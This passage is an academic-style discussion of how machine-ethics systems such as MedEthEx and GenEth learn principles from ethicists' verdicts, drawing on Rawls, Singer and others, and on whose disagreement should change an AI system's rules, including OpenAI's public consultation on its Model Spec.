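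Errors do the most damage when they all concern the same type of case. Diochnos presents a theorem by Kearns and Li about an adversary who can replace some of the examples with others of their choosing. Once the adversary controls 9.1% of the examples, no method can guarantee a rule that is wrong about fewer than 10% of cases. The proof uses two rules that differ only on one type of case, which makes up 10% of the total. The adversary supplies only cases of that type, always with the wrong label. At 9.1%, the wrong labels on that type are as common as the right ones, so the examples no longer favour either rule.

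Ethicists who share a view aren't adversaries, and they may be right. But if they care strongly about one type of patient and enter many cases about such patients, the learner reaches the same deadlock even though only a small share of verdicts is in dispute. This could easily happen with GenEth, because its users choose which cases to enter.

More often, a group with its own view will be outvoted. Suppose ten ethicists judge several patients, and three of the ten dissent on each one. The dissenters might be a different three each time, who have made mistakes, or the same three, who believe that doctors should respect even confused refusals. The learner returns the same principle either way, because the number of verdicts on each side is the same. Angluin and Laird's method estimates the error rate as the disagreement rate of the best-fitting rule, which is 30% in both situations. When the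 same three dissent each time, that 30% is the share of ethicists who hold a different view, but the learner leaves their view out of the principle as if their verdicts were mistakes.

This is a real danger in bioethics. In Räsänen and colleagues' survey, most bioethicists accepted voluntary euthanasia, but most of the theists among them did not. A learner that tolerates some errors would probably learn from such answers a principle that permits euthanasia, and treat the theists' objections as noise.

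A majority vote overrules minorities, but a learner that also favors short rules can overrule everyone who judged a case. In the example with ten verdicts, only two ethicists judged the cancer patient. They would have won any vote on his case, but eight verdicts about someone else outweighed theirs.

If designers record who gave each verdict, they can check whether the dissenters share a view. If exactly three of ten ethicists dissent at random on each of two patients, the chance that the same three dissent both times is one in 120. For three patients, it is one in 14,400. Repeated dissent by the same three is therefore strong evidence against mistakes spread randomly among the ethicists, although those three could be unusually careless rather than share a view. To check, the designers can run the learner on the dissenters' verdicts alone. The dissenters probably share a view if a short principle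 fits their verdicts well, but carelessness is more likely if the verdicts contradict each other.

Learning from one person at a time also helps. Law and colleagues did this with 60 people who had compared ten cars in pairs. Some gave circular preferences, which no set of ILASP's preference rules could fit. The program learned separate rules for each person and correctly predicted 88% of the comparisons it hadn't seen, or 86% when they involved a car that was new to it. Because it didn't combine people's answers, it could tolerate each person's inconsistencies without treating an unusual taste as an error. A program could learn from ethicists' verdicts in the same way, but each ethicist would have to judge far more cases than the four or six that the Andersons' programs learned from.

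Tolerating errors has an advantage over refusing verdicts that conflict with earlier ones, because the verdicts that the principle gets wrong stay in the case base and can change the principle if enough similar ones arrive later. The program can also list all of these verdicts with the names of the ethicists who gave them. If the same few names keep appearing, the designers should talk to those ethicists before anyone uses the principle.

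## Whose verdict counts as a counterexample

Suppose a patient refuses a treatment because of false rumours. Accepting his refusal would cause him some harm, but he would lose no other benefit. This is one of the two cases that MedEthEx's training verdicts did not settle. Under the learned principle, the doctor should try again to persuade him. Suppose an ethicist says instead that the doctor should accept the refusal.

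This verdict alone doesn't refute the principle. The recommendation to try again depends on the principle, on the assumption that three duties cover everything relevant, and on the scores somebody gave each action. If the ethicist disagrees, either the ethicist is wrong or at least one of these is, and logic can't settle which. The verdict becomes a counterexample to the principle only if the designers trust it more than they trust the rest. MedEthEx's designers made that choice in advance by having the program always keep the verdict and change the principle.

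Philosophers face the same choice when they argue from cases. Singer (2015), in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, points out that most people think it seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, but don't condemn those who fail to save a child in a developing country at a similar cost. Singer wants them to change their view about the distant child, but he accepts that exposing an incoherence only offers people a choice, since they could also become coherent by deciding that it is fine to let the child in the pond drown. Hardly anyone decides this, because people are far more confident that letting that child drown is wrong than they are about anything that conflicts with it.

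### Four powers

The people who give verdicts shape a principle, but so do those who choose the cases, set the features and their degrees, and decide what happens when judges disagree. Who fills these roles varies by system.

| System | Who chooses the cases | Who sets features and degrees | Who gives the verdict | Who decides when judges split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedEthEx | The project team | Beauchamp and Childress supply the duties, and the ethicist scores them | Two authors of a book and the project's ethicist | Nobody, because the team looks for agreed cases |
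| GenEth | The ethicist using it | The same ethicist | The same ethicist | Nobody, though the program asks the user to find a difference between clashing cases |
| Moral Machine study | The researchers | The researchers, in the role of experts | Visitors to the website | The majority |
| Precedent-based robot | Nobody, because cases arise in use | Whoever lists the factors, and each judge picks a reason from them | Whoever the robot asks | The earlier judge, unless the later one cites a new factor |

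Three people supplied all of MedEthEx's verdicts. Anderson and colleagues justify relying on their own ethicist by saying that this person's views "reflect a general consensus", but they cite no evidence. In the later Ethical Turing Test, the project's ethicist was the only one of five who never disagreed with the program.

Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, object that MedEthEx can't learn from two trainers who disagree, so it can only approximate what its own trainer would advise. It can learn from several trainers if their verdicts don't contradict each other. But the objection is fair when ethicists disagree, because the program then gives one side's answer, and doctors may mistake it for the answer of medical ethics as a whole.

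In the Moral Machine study, which looks far more democratic, Awad and colleagues still controlled which features were included, among them age and gender. The German committee on automated vehicles had strictly prohibited any distinction based on age, gender or other personal features, and Awad and colleagues cite this rule as hard to argue against. They don't defend using such features to guide policy, and say they included them because the public will notice who died in a crash. They also admit that the choice of features is often debatable and biased, and suggest that citizens help make it, with experts screening the results.

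A hospital could divide the powers in the same way, with ethicists choosing the features and doctors, patients or the public giving the verdicts. Whether it should do so depends on what each group is good at.

### Rawls's competent judges

The Andersons model their method on the work of John Rawls, who gave his first account of whose judgments to trust in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (Rawls, 1951). Rawls wanted a reasonable method for deciding between conflicting interests, and he began by describing a competent moral judge. Such a person has:

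- at least normal intelligence;
- the knowledge of the world that an average intelligent person has, plus the facts of the case;
- the habit of looking for reasons on both sides, reconsidering opinions and allowing for one's own prejudices;
- a sympathetic understanding of the interests at stake, from experience or imagination.

Rawls refuses to define a judge's competence by the principles the judge accepts. He wants to use competent judges' agreement as evidence for principles, and the argument would be circular if he had picked the judges for holding them. He also refuses to define competence by race, class or membership of an institution, and calls doing so a mark of ideology.

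Many ethicists would qualify as competent judges on Rawls's list, but so would many nurses, because nothing on it requires a philosophy degree. Rawls admits that his tests are vague and that some people would be borderline. Someone therefore has to decide who is competent, and that person could easily favour judges who think alike. Alican (2017) complains in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics* that Rawls's procedure produces a more doctrinaire outcome than its promise of objectivity should have allowed.

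Rawls counts only some of a competent judge's verdicts, which he calls considered judgments. The judge must have nothing to gain or fear from the decision, must inquire carefully into the facts, and must feel certain of the answer. Everyone concerned must have a fair chance to state their side. The conflict must be real, and preferably of a kind that is common in ordinary life and not especially difficult. Competent judges must also give the same verdict on similar cases at other times and places. If they decide one way one day and another way the next, or if a third of them take each side and the rest don't know, none of those verdicts count.

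These conditions are stricter than the Andersons' consensus rule, which doesn't require verdicts to be stable over time. They would exclude every verdict in the Moral Machine study, because the crashes were hypothetical. MedEthEx's verdicts come closer to meeting them, since patients really do refuse treatment. But the ethicists judged written descriptions, and the man who refused facial surgery never had the chance to explain himself.

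Rawls also requires that the judge not reach the verdict by consciously applying an ethical principle, because such a verdict can't test that principle. If a utilitarian derives a verdict from utilitarianism, its agreement with the theory is not evidence for the theory. Ethicists presumably judge this way more often, because they have spent their careers on moral theories, so the condition might exclude more of an ethicist's verdicts than of a nurse's.

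### When the principle should win

Rawls next looks for principles that would produce the same verdicts, case by case, if a competent person applied them deliberately. This gives the verdicts great authority, but he doesn't let them win every clash. He tests a principle in four ways:

1. It matches the considered judgments of competent judges.
2. Competent judges come to accept it after free and open discussion.
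3. It settles existing disputes and difficult new cases in a way that nearly all of them find acceptable.
4. It holds its own against some of their judgments, so that when people see the conflict, they decide that the judgment was mistaken.

Rawls illustrates the fourth test with blame. People often condemn others for traits those people couldn't have changed even if they had wanted to. When someone points out that this conflicts with a rule against such blame, they often keep the rule and withdraw the judgment. Rawls would like to find a cause for the mistake, such as a false belief or a narrow bias, but he doesn't insist on one.

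MedEthEx's principle could hardly pass this test, because each of its clauses rests on a single training verdict. Rawls says that nothing is gained by having a separate principle for each case or class of cases. When one new verdict conflicts with such a clause, there is no reason to side with the clause. The ethicist's verdict in the opening example should therefore prevail, since no stored verdict supports the recommendation to try again.

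If a principle had matched hundreds of verdicts from many judges and survived years of criticism, a single ethicist who disagreed with it would be more likely to be wrong than the principle, unless the case involved something new. It makes sense for a verdict to lose authority as the principle gains support, but a program that always treats the verdict as correct can't make this adjustment.

### Are moral philosophers experts?

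Rawls's judges need no special training. *Moral Experts* (Singer, 1972) makes the best-known argument that training helps, and rejects the view, common at the time, that philosophers have no business telling people what to do. Singer writes that being honest or charitable is often simple, but the two can clash, for instance when a rich person overpays someone by mistake and the extra money could feed the starving. To resolve such conflicts well, people have to gather information, decide what is relevant, combine it with their moral views and watch for their own biases. Singer expects someone who knows moral concepts and arguments and has plenty of time to reach a sound conclusion more often than someone without these advantages.

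Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, compares moral philosophers to people who have prepared for an important moral decision. Before deciding whether to become vegetarian, for example, people often collect facts, think about similar cases and talk to friends whose judgment they respect, because they expect to judge better afterwards. Moral philosophers do the same for a living, with better knowledge of the arguments and with colleagues who look for mistakes. If preparation makes my future self more reliable than I am now, it should make philosophers more reliable than the average person. Lohmar doesn't claim that they are as reliable as doctors or engineers are in their own fields.

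The comparison is persuasive, but it supports only verdicts that follow real preparation. An ethicist who enters a quick reaction into GenEth has skipped the activities meant to improve the verdict. The comparison also doesn't help us choose between two philosophers who both prepared thoroughly and still disagree.

Critics doubt that philosophers' training gives them this kind of authority. Archard (2011) argues, in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, that philosophers ultimately base even a developed moral theory on common-sense morality, the basic rules that ordinary people know and live by. Gordon (2014), in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts!*, rejects this argument. The argument does seem too quick, since people can know that they should prevent harm and respect others' choices without knowing what to do when the two conflict, the only situation where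 MedEthEx is useful. Archard himself allows that only philosophers may be able to develop a full set of moral judgments. He has a stronger argument that even if philosophers have some expertise, they shouldn't want others to defer to them, because deference conflicts with autonomy and democracy.

Dowding, another critic, also argues that superior knowledge of what is moral is not a reason to give people authority. He describes a common view that ethicists' expertise lies instead in giving considered responses to the problems that new technologies create. Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley (2014), in *Rethinking Moral Expertise*, think the debate has stalled because philosophers misunderstand expertise, and they emphasise tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words. If moral judgment depends on such knowledge, an experienced nurse may have much of it, and a few whole numbers won't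 capture it.

A designer's hardest problem is identifying the experts. Schuster and Kilov compare ethicists with dermatologists. If two dermatologists disagree about whether a mole is cancerous, a biopsy can settle it. No such test exists for two ethicists who disagree about the cancer patient, so a designer can't use their track records to decide whom to trust. The designer could still check whether an ethicist knows the facts, contradicts earlier verdicts or changes answers when the wording changes. These checks can expose a bad judge, but two ethicists with opposite views could both pass.

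### What order effects do to the case for experts

Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of cases influences philosophers about as much as it influences other people. This seems to count against Singer's argument, because experts are supposed to be good at avoiding bias.

Some philosophers respond with what Rini calls the expertise defence in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*. The public's mistaken intuitions about how objects move don't make anyone doubt physics, and on this view philosophers' trained intuitions deserve similar trust. The analogy is a weak reply to Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who tested the experts themselves, including specialists in ethics, and found that training hadn't protected them. Physicists, unlike ethicists, can also check their intuitions against experiments.

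Lohmar has a better reply, which is that a bias would cancel the advantages of training only if it were both specific to philosophers and very strong. The order effects are strong, but other people show them too, so philosophers could still be more reliable overall. The bias most likely to be specific to philosophers is a tendency to look for support for views they already hold, and Lohmar expects their colleagues' objections to counteract it.

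This reply defends the comparison with the public but not the individual verdict. If presenting the cases in a different order would have changed an ethicist's answer, that answer shouldn't overturn a principle, however well trained the ethicist is. Rawls's stability condition handles this problem better than any argument about expertise, because it excludes unstable verdicts without excluding the ethicist who gave them. A program could apply the condition by counting a verdict as a counterexample only if the ethicist repeats it later, when the cases are reordered and reworded.

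Ethicists' training qualifies them better to choose the features than to give the final verdict. In the 2015 lecture, Singer quotes the philosopher C. D. Broad, who denied that philosophers should tell people what to do but thought they should analyse moral concepts, draw distinctions and clear up confusions. Deciding whether an earlier death counts as a harm or a lost benefit is this kind of work, and other people can check the reasons for the answer even if they disagree about the patient.

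### Can opinions show what is right?

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, object to learning ethical principles from anyone's opinions, including those of ethicists. They appeal to the gap between "is" and "ought", arguing that no valid argument leads from purely non-normative premises to a relevantly normative conclusion. For example, the moral claim "Lying is unethical" doesn't follow from "Many people find deception to be unethical", which describes people's opinions. Adding the premise that machines ought to have our values no matter what might make the argument valid, but a designer would have to defend that premise with something other than more facts about people's opinions.

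MedEthEx's reasoning has the same gap. The program stores an ethicist's judgment that the doctor should try again with the cancer patient. To conclude that the doctor should try again, the designers also need the premise that this ethicist is usually right about such cases. Kim and colleagues are correct that the stored verdicts can't supply this premise. But Rawls, Singer and Lohmar all offer reasons to believe something like it, so Kim and colleagues' argument proves that designers have to justify their choice of judges, not that learning from ethicists is a mistake. Anderson and colleagues gave their justification in a single parenthesis.

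Kim and colleagues also deny the premise, citing Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments among others. They conclude that a learning system needs independently justified principles from ethical theory even to evaluate its training data. Learning those principles from the same data would be circular. Rawls worried about the reverse circle, testing principles with verdicts that judges had derived from them.

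In their alternative, philosophers supply the principles and machine learning supplies only facts. The designers write each of the machine's rules as an action plan, which specifies what to do if certain facts hold. Applying a principle to the plan produces a factual statement, called a test proposition, which must be true for the plan to be ethical. Suppose a medical adviser's plan is to exaggerate the dangers whenever a patient refuses a safe drug because of false rumours. One of their principles, generalisation, requires that a plan would still work if everyone with the same reasons followed it. The test proposition is that patients would still believe doctors' warnings even if all doctors exaggerated. Researchers could investigate that with surveys, and nobody's opinion about whether exaggerating is wrong would affect the result.

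This avoids the problem of biased verdicts, but it shifts the authority to whoever chooses the principles. Kim and colleagues say they don't attempt to defend their principles in the paper, and refer readers to the literature. Philosophers disagree about principles too, and they often test them against cases. The Andersons rejected utilitarianism because of a verdict about a case. If philosophers use verdicts to help decide which principles are justified, the principles aren't fully independent of those verdicts.

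### Lucky inputs

Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, similarly worries that a system that learns norms solely from people will learn good ones only if it is lucky enough to have good teachers. His example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and soon repeated their racist and sexist remarks. Olson proposes to test how much a system depends on luck by training it first on correct moral labels and then on reversed ones. Its judgments about conventions, such as what to wear to a meeting, should change with the data, but its judgments about harming people should not.

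A version of this test works on MedEthEx's four training patients. If somebody reversed all four verdicts, the program could not learn from them. The doctor would then have to challenge the rumours patient, who has little to lose, but accept the refusal of facial surgery, where far more is at stake. No principle made of minimum duty differences can fit both verdicts. The duties and the form of the clauses therefore keep the program from learning from some bad teachers, because they make it count harm as a reason against an action and benefit as a reason for it.

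The protection is limited. There are sixteen ways to assign "accept" or "try again" to the four patients, and checking them in pairs shows that ten contain no contradiction. The program would learn equally well from any of these ten, including one in which the doctor accepts every refusal and one in which the doctor challenges all four patients, even the religious man whose decision is fully autonomous. It learned the Andersons' principle, rather than one based on the other nine sets of verdicts, only because of the choice of judge.

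Olson wants a machine to check what it learns against moral first principles, so that it could reject, rather than treat as evidence, a claim that some group should be hated. A serious objection, which he raises himself, is that somebody has to write those principles into the machine, and this may just rank the people who write them above the people the machine meets later. He replies that the principles should be extremely abstract and so depend less on any one society's outlook, but he doesn't think this fully answers the objection.

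Abstract principles can give a designer good grounds to reject a hateful verdict, and they would have been enough to stop Tay. They are much less help in choosing between two thoughtful verdicts, because ethicists who disagree already accept that harm is bad and that autonomy matters. Ross's duties are about as abstract as the principles Olson wants, but the Andersons still needed verdicts because those duties conflict.

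### The people affected

Schuster and Kilov think that everyone an AI system affects should have good reason to accept its decisions, even the ones they disagree with. They describe two reasons, either of which would be enough. People can accept a decision because the system is likely to be right, as they trust an airline pilot, or because the procedure behind it was fair, as they accept an election their candidate lost. Schuster and Kilov argue that current methods of training AI on human judgments provide neither reason on controversial questions.

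A reliable judge's verdict against a principle is evidence that the principle is wrong. A public vote against it may be a good reason to stop using it even if it is right, just as voters can repeal a wise law. Designers confuse these two kinds of reason when they treat a vote as refuting a principle, or when they ignore the vote because the voters aren't experts.

Scale makes fairness more important. Schuster and Kilov point out that human drivers sometimes protect themselves at a pedestrian's expense, but do so unpredictably. If every driverless car protected its passengers, pedestrians would face a risk built into the whole transport system. Similarly, a program that never accepts a confused refusal could affect every patient in the country, while a doctor with the same policy affects her own patients.

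Rawls requires that the people affected be able to state their side, but that the judge have no personal stake in the outcome. A patient could therefore give his side but not judge his own case. This suits a dispute between two people with opposing claims better than it suits MedEthEx's dilemma, where the outcome mostly affects the patient. Treating him as biased about his own life would defeat the purpose of respecting his autonomy.

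Patients also have the best claim to set some of the degrees. Rawls says people understand an interest best when they have experienced it. The man with the facial growth knows better than any ethicist how much rejection has hurt him, although the depression the doctor suspects may distort his view of what surgery could change. Patients who once refused such an operation and later had it could help the ethicist score the benefit, even if they never gave a verdict on his case.

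### The public's ratings of language models

Some researchers have started asking the public to rate moral judgments made by people and by language models. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed 299 American adults moral evaluations written by people and by GPT-4, without telling them which was which. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations higher on almost every measure, including trustworthiness. Dillion and colleagues (2025) then compared advice from a newer model, GPT-4o, with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times column "The Ethicist". Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his.

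Good writing could explain part of this. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, researchers tried to reduce differences in style by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example. They used twenty dilemmas from his column and asked people with experience of ethical decisions whether his advice or GPT-4's was more useful.

High ratings don't give a language model's verdict the authority to overturn a principle. They measure how convincing people find the advice, and if the public could reliably recognise the right answer, a designer could ask the public directly. A model's agreement with the majority of a panel isn't independent evidence either, because the model learns from human writing and from human ratings of its answers, and may have learned the same mistake from the same sources. It could still be useful, for example by suggesting features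 that the ethicists overlooked or finding cases where their principle gives a strange answer.

### OpenAI's consultation

The largest AI companies also have to decide whose disagreement changes their rules. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a consultation with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant read 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking.

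To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the document. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. But OpenAI acknowledges that the model had been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the document. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the text.

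OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes. They called a proposal a clarification if participants wanted something the Model Spec was already meant to include but expressed badly, and a change of principle if participants wanted something that conflicted with it. The company reviewed the proposals internally, adopted some, deferred others, and set the rest aside "based on principle or feasibility". It was least likely to adopt changes to the rules with the highest authority.

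Participants therefore gave the verdicts, while OpenAI chose the cases, supplied the responses, interpreted the disagreements and decided which of them counted. It never asked participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes consultations like this as a way to help keep humanity in control of how people use AI and how companies shape its behaviour. That description gives the process too much credit, because the company could reject any proposal.

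OpenAI has a good reason not to let the participants' rankings decide everything. Someone who judges a single political message can't see what would happen if millions of people received messages tailored to persuade them, and the company weighed such risks in its review. It is legitimate to set aside a counterexample when the person judging it lacked a relevant fact. OpenAI could have told the participants about these risks and asked them again. Each new answer would have shown whether the participant had disagreed with the company for lack of that information or because of different values.
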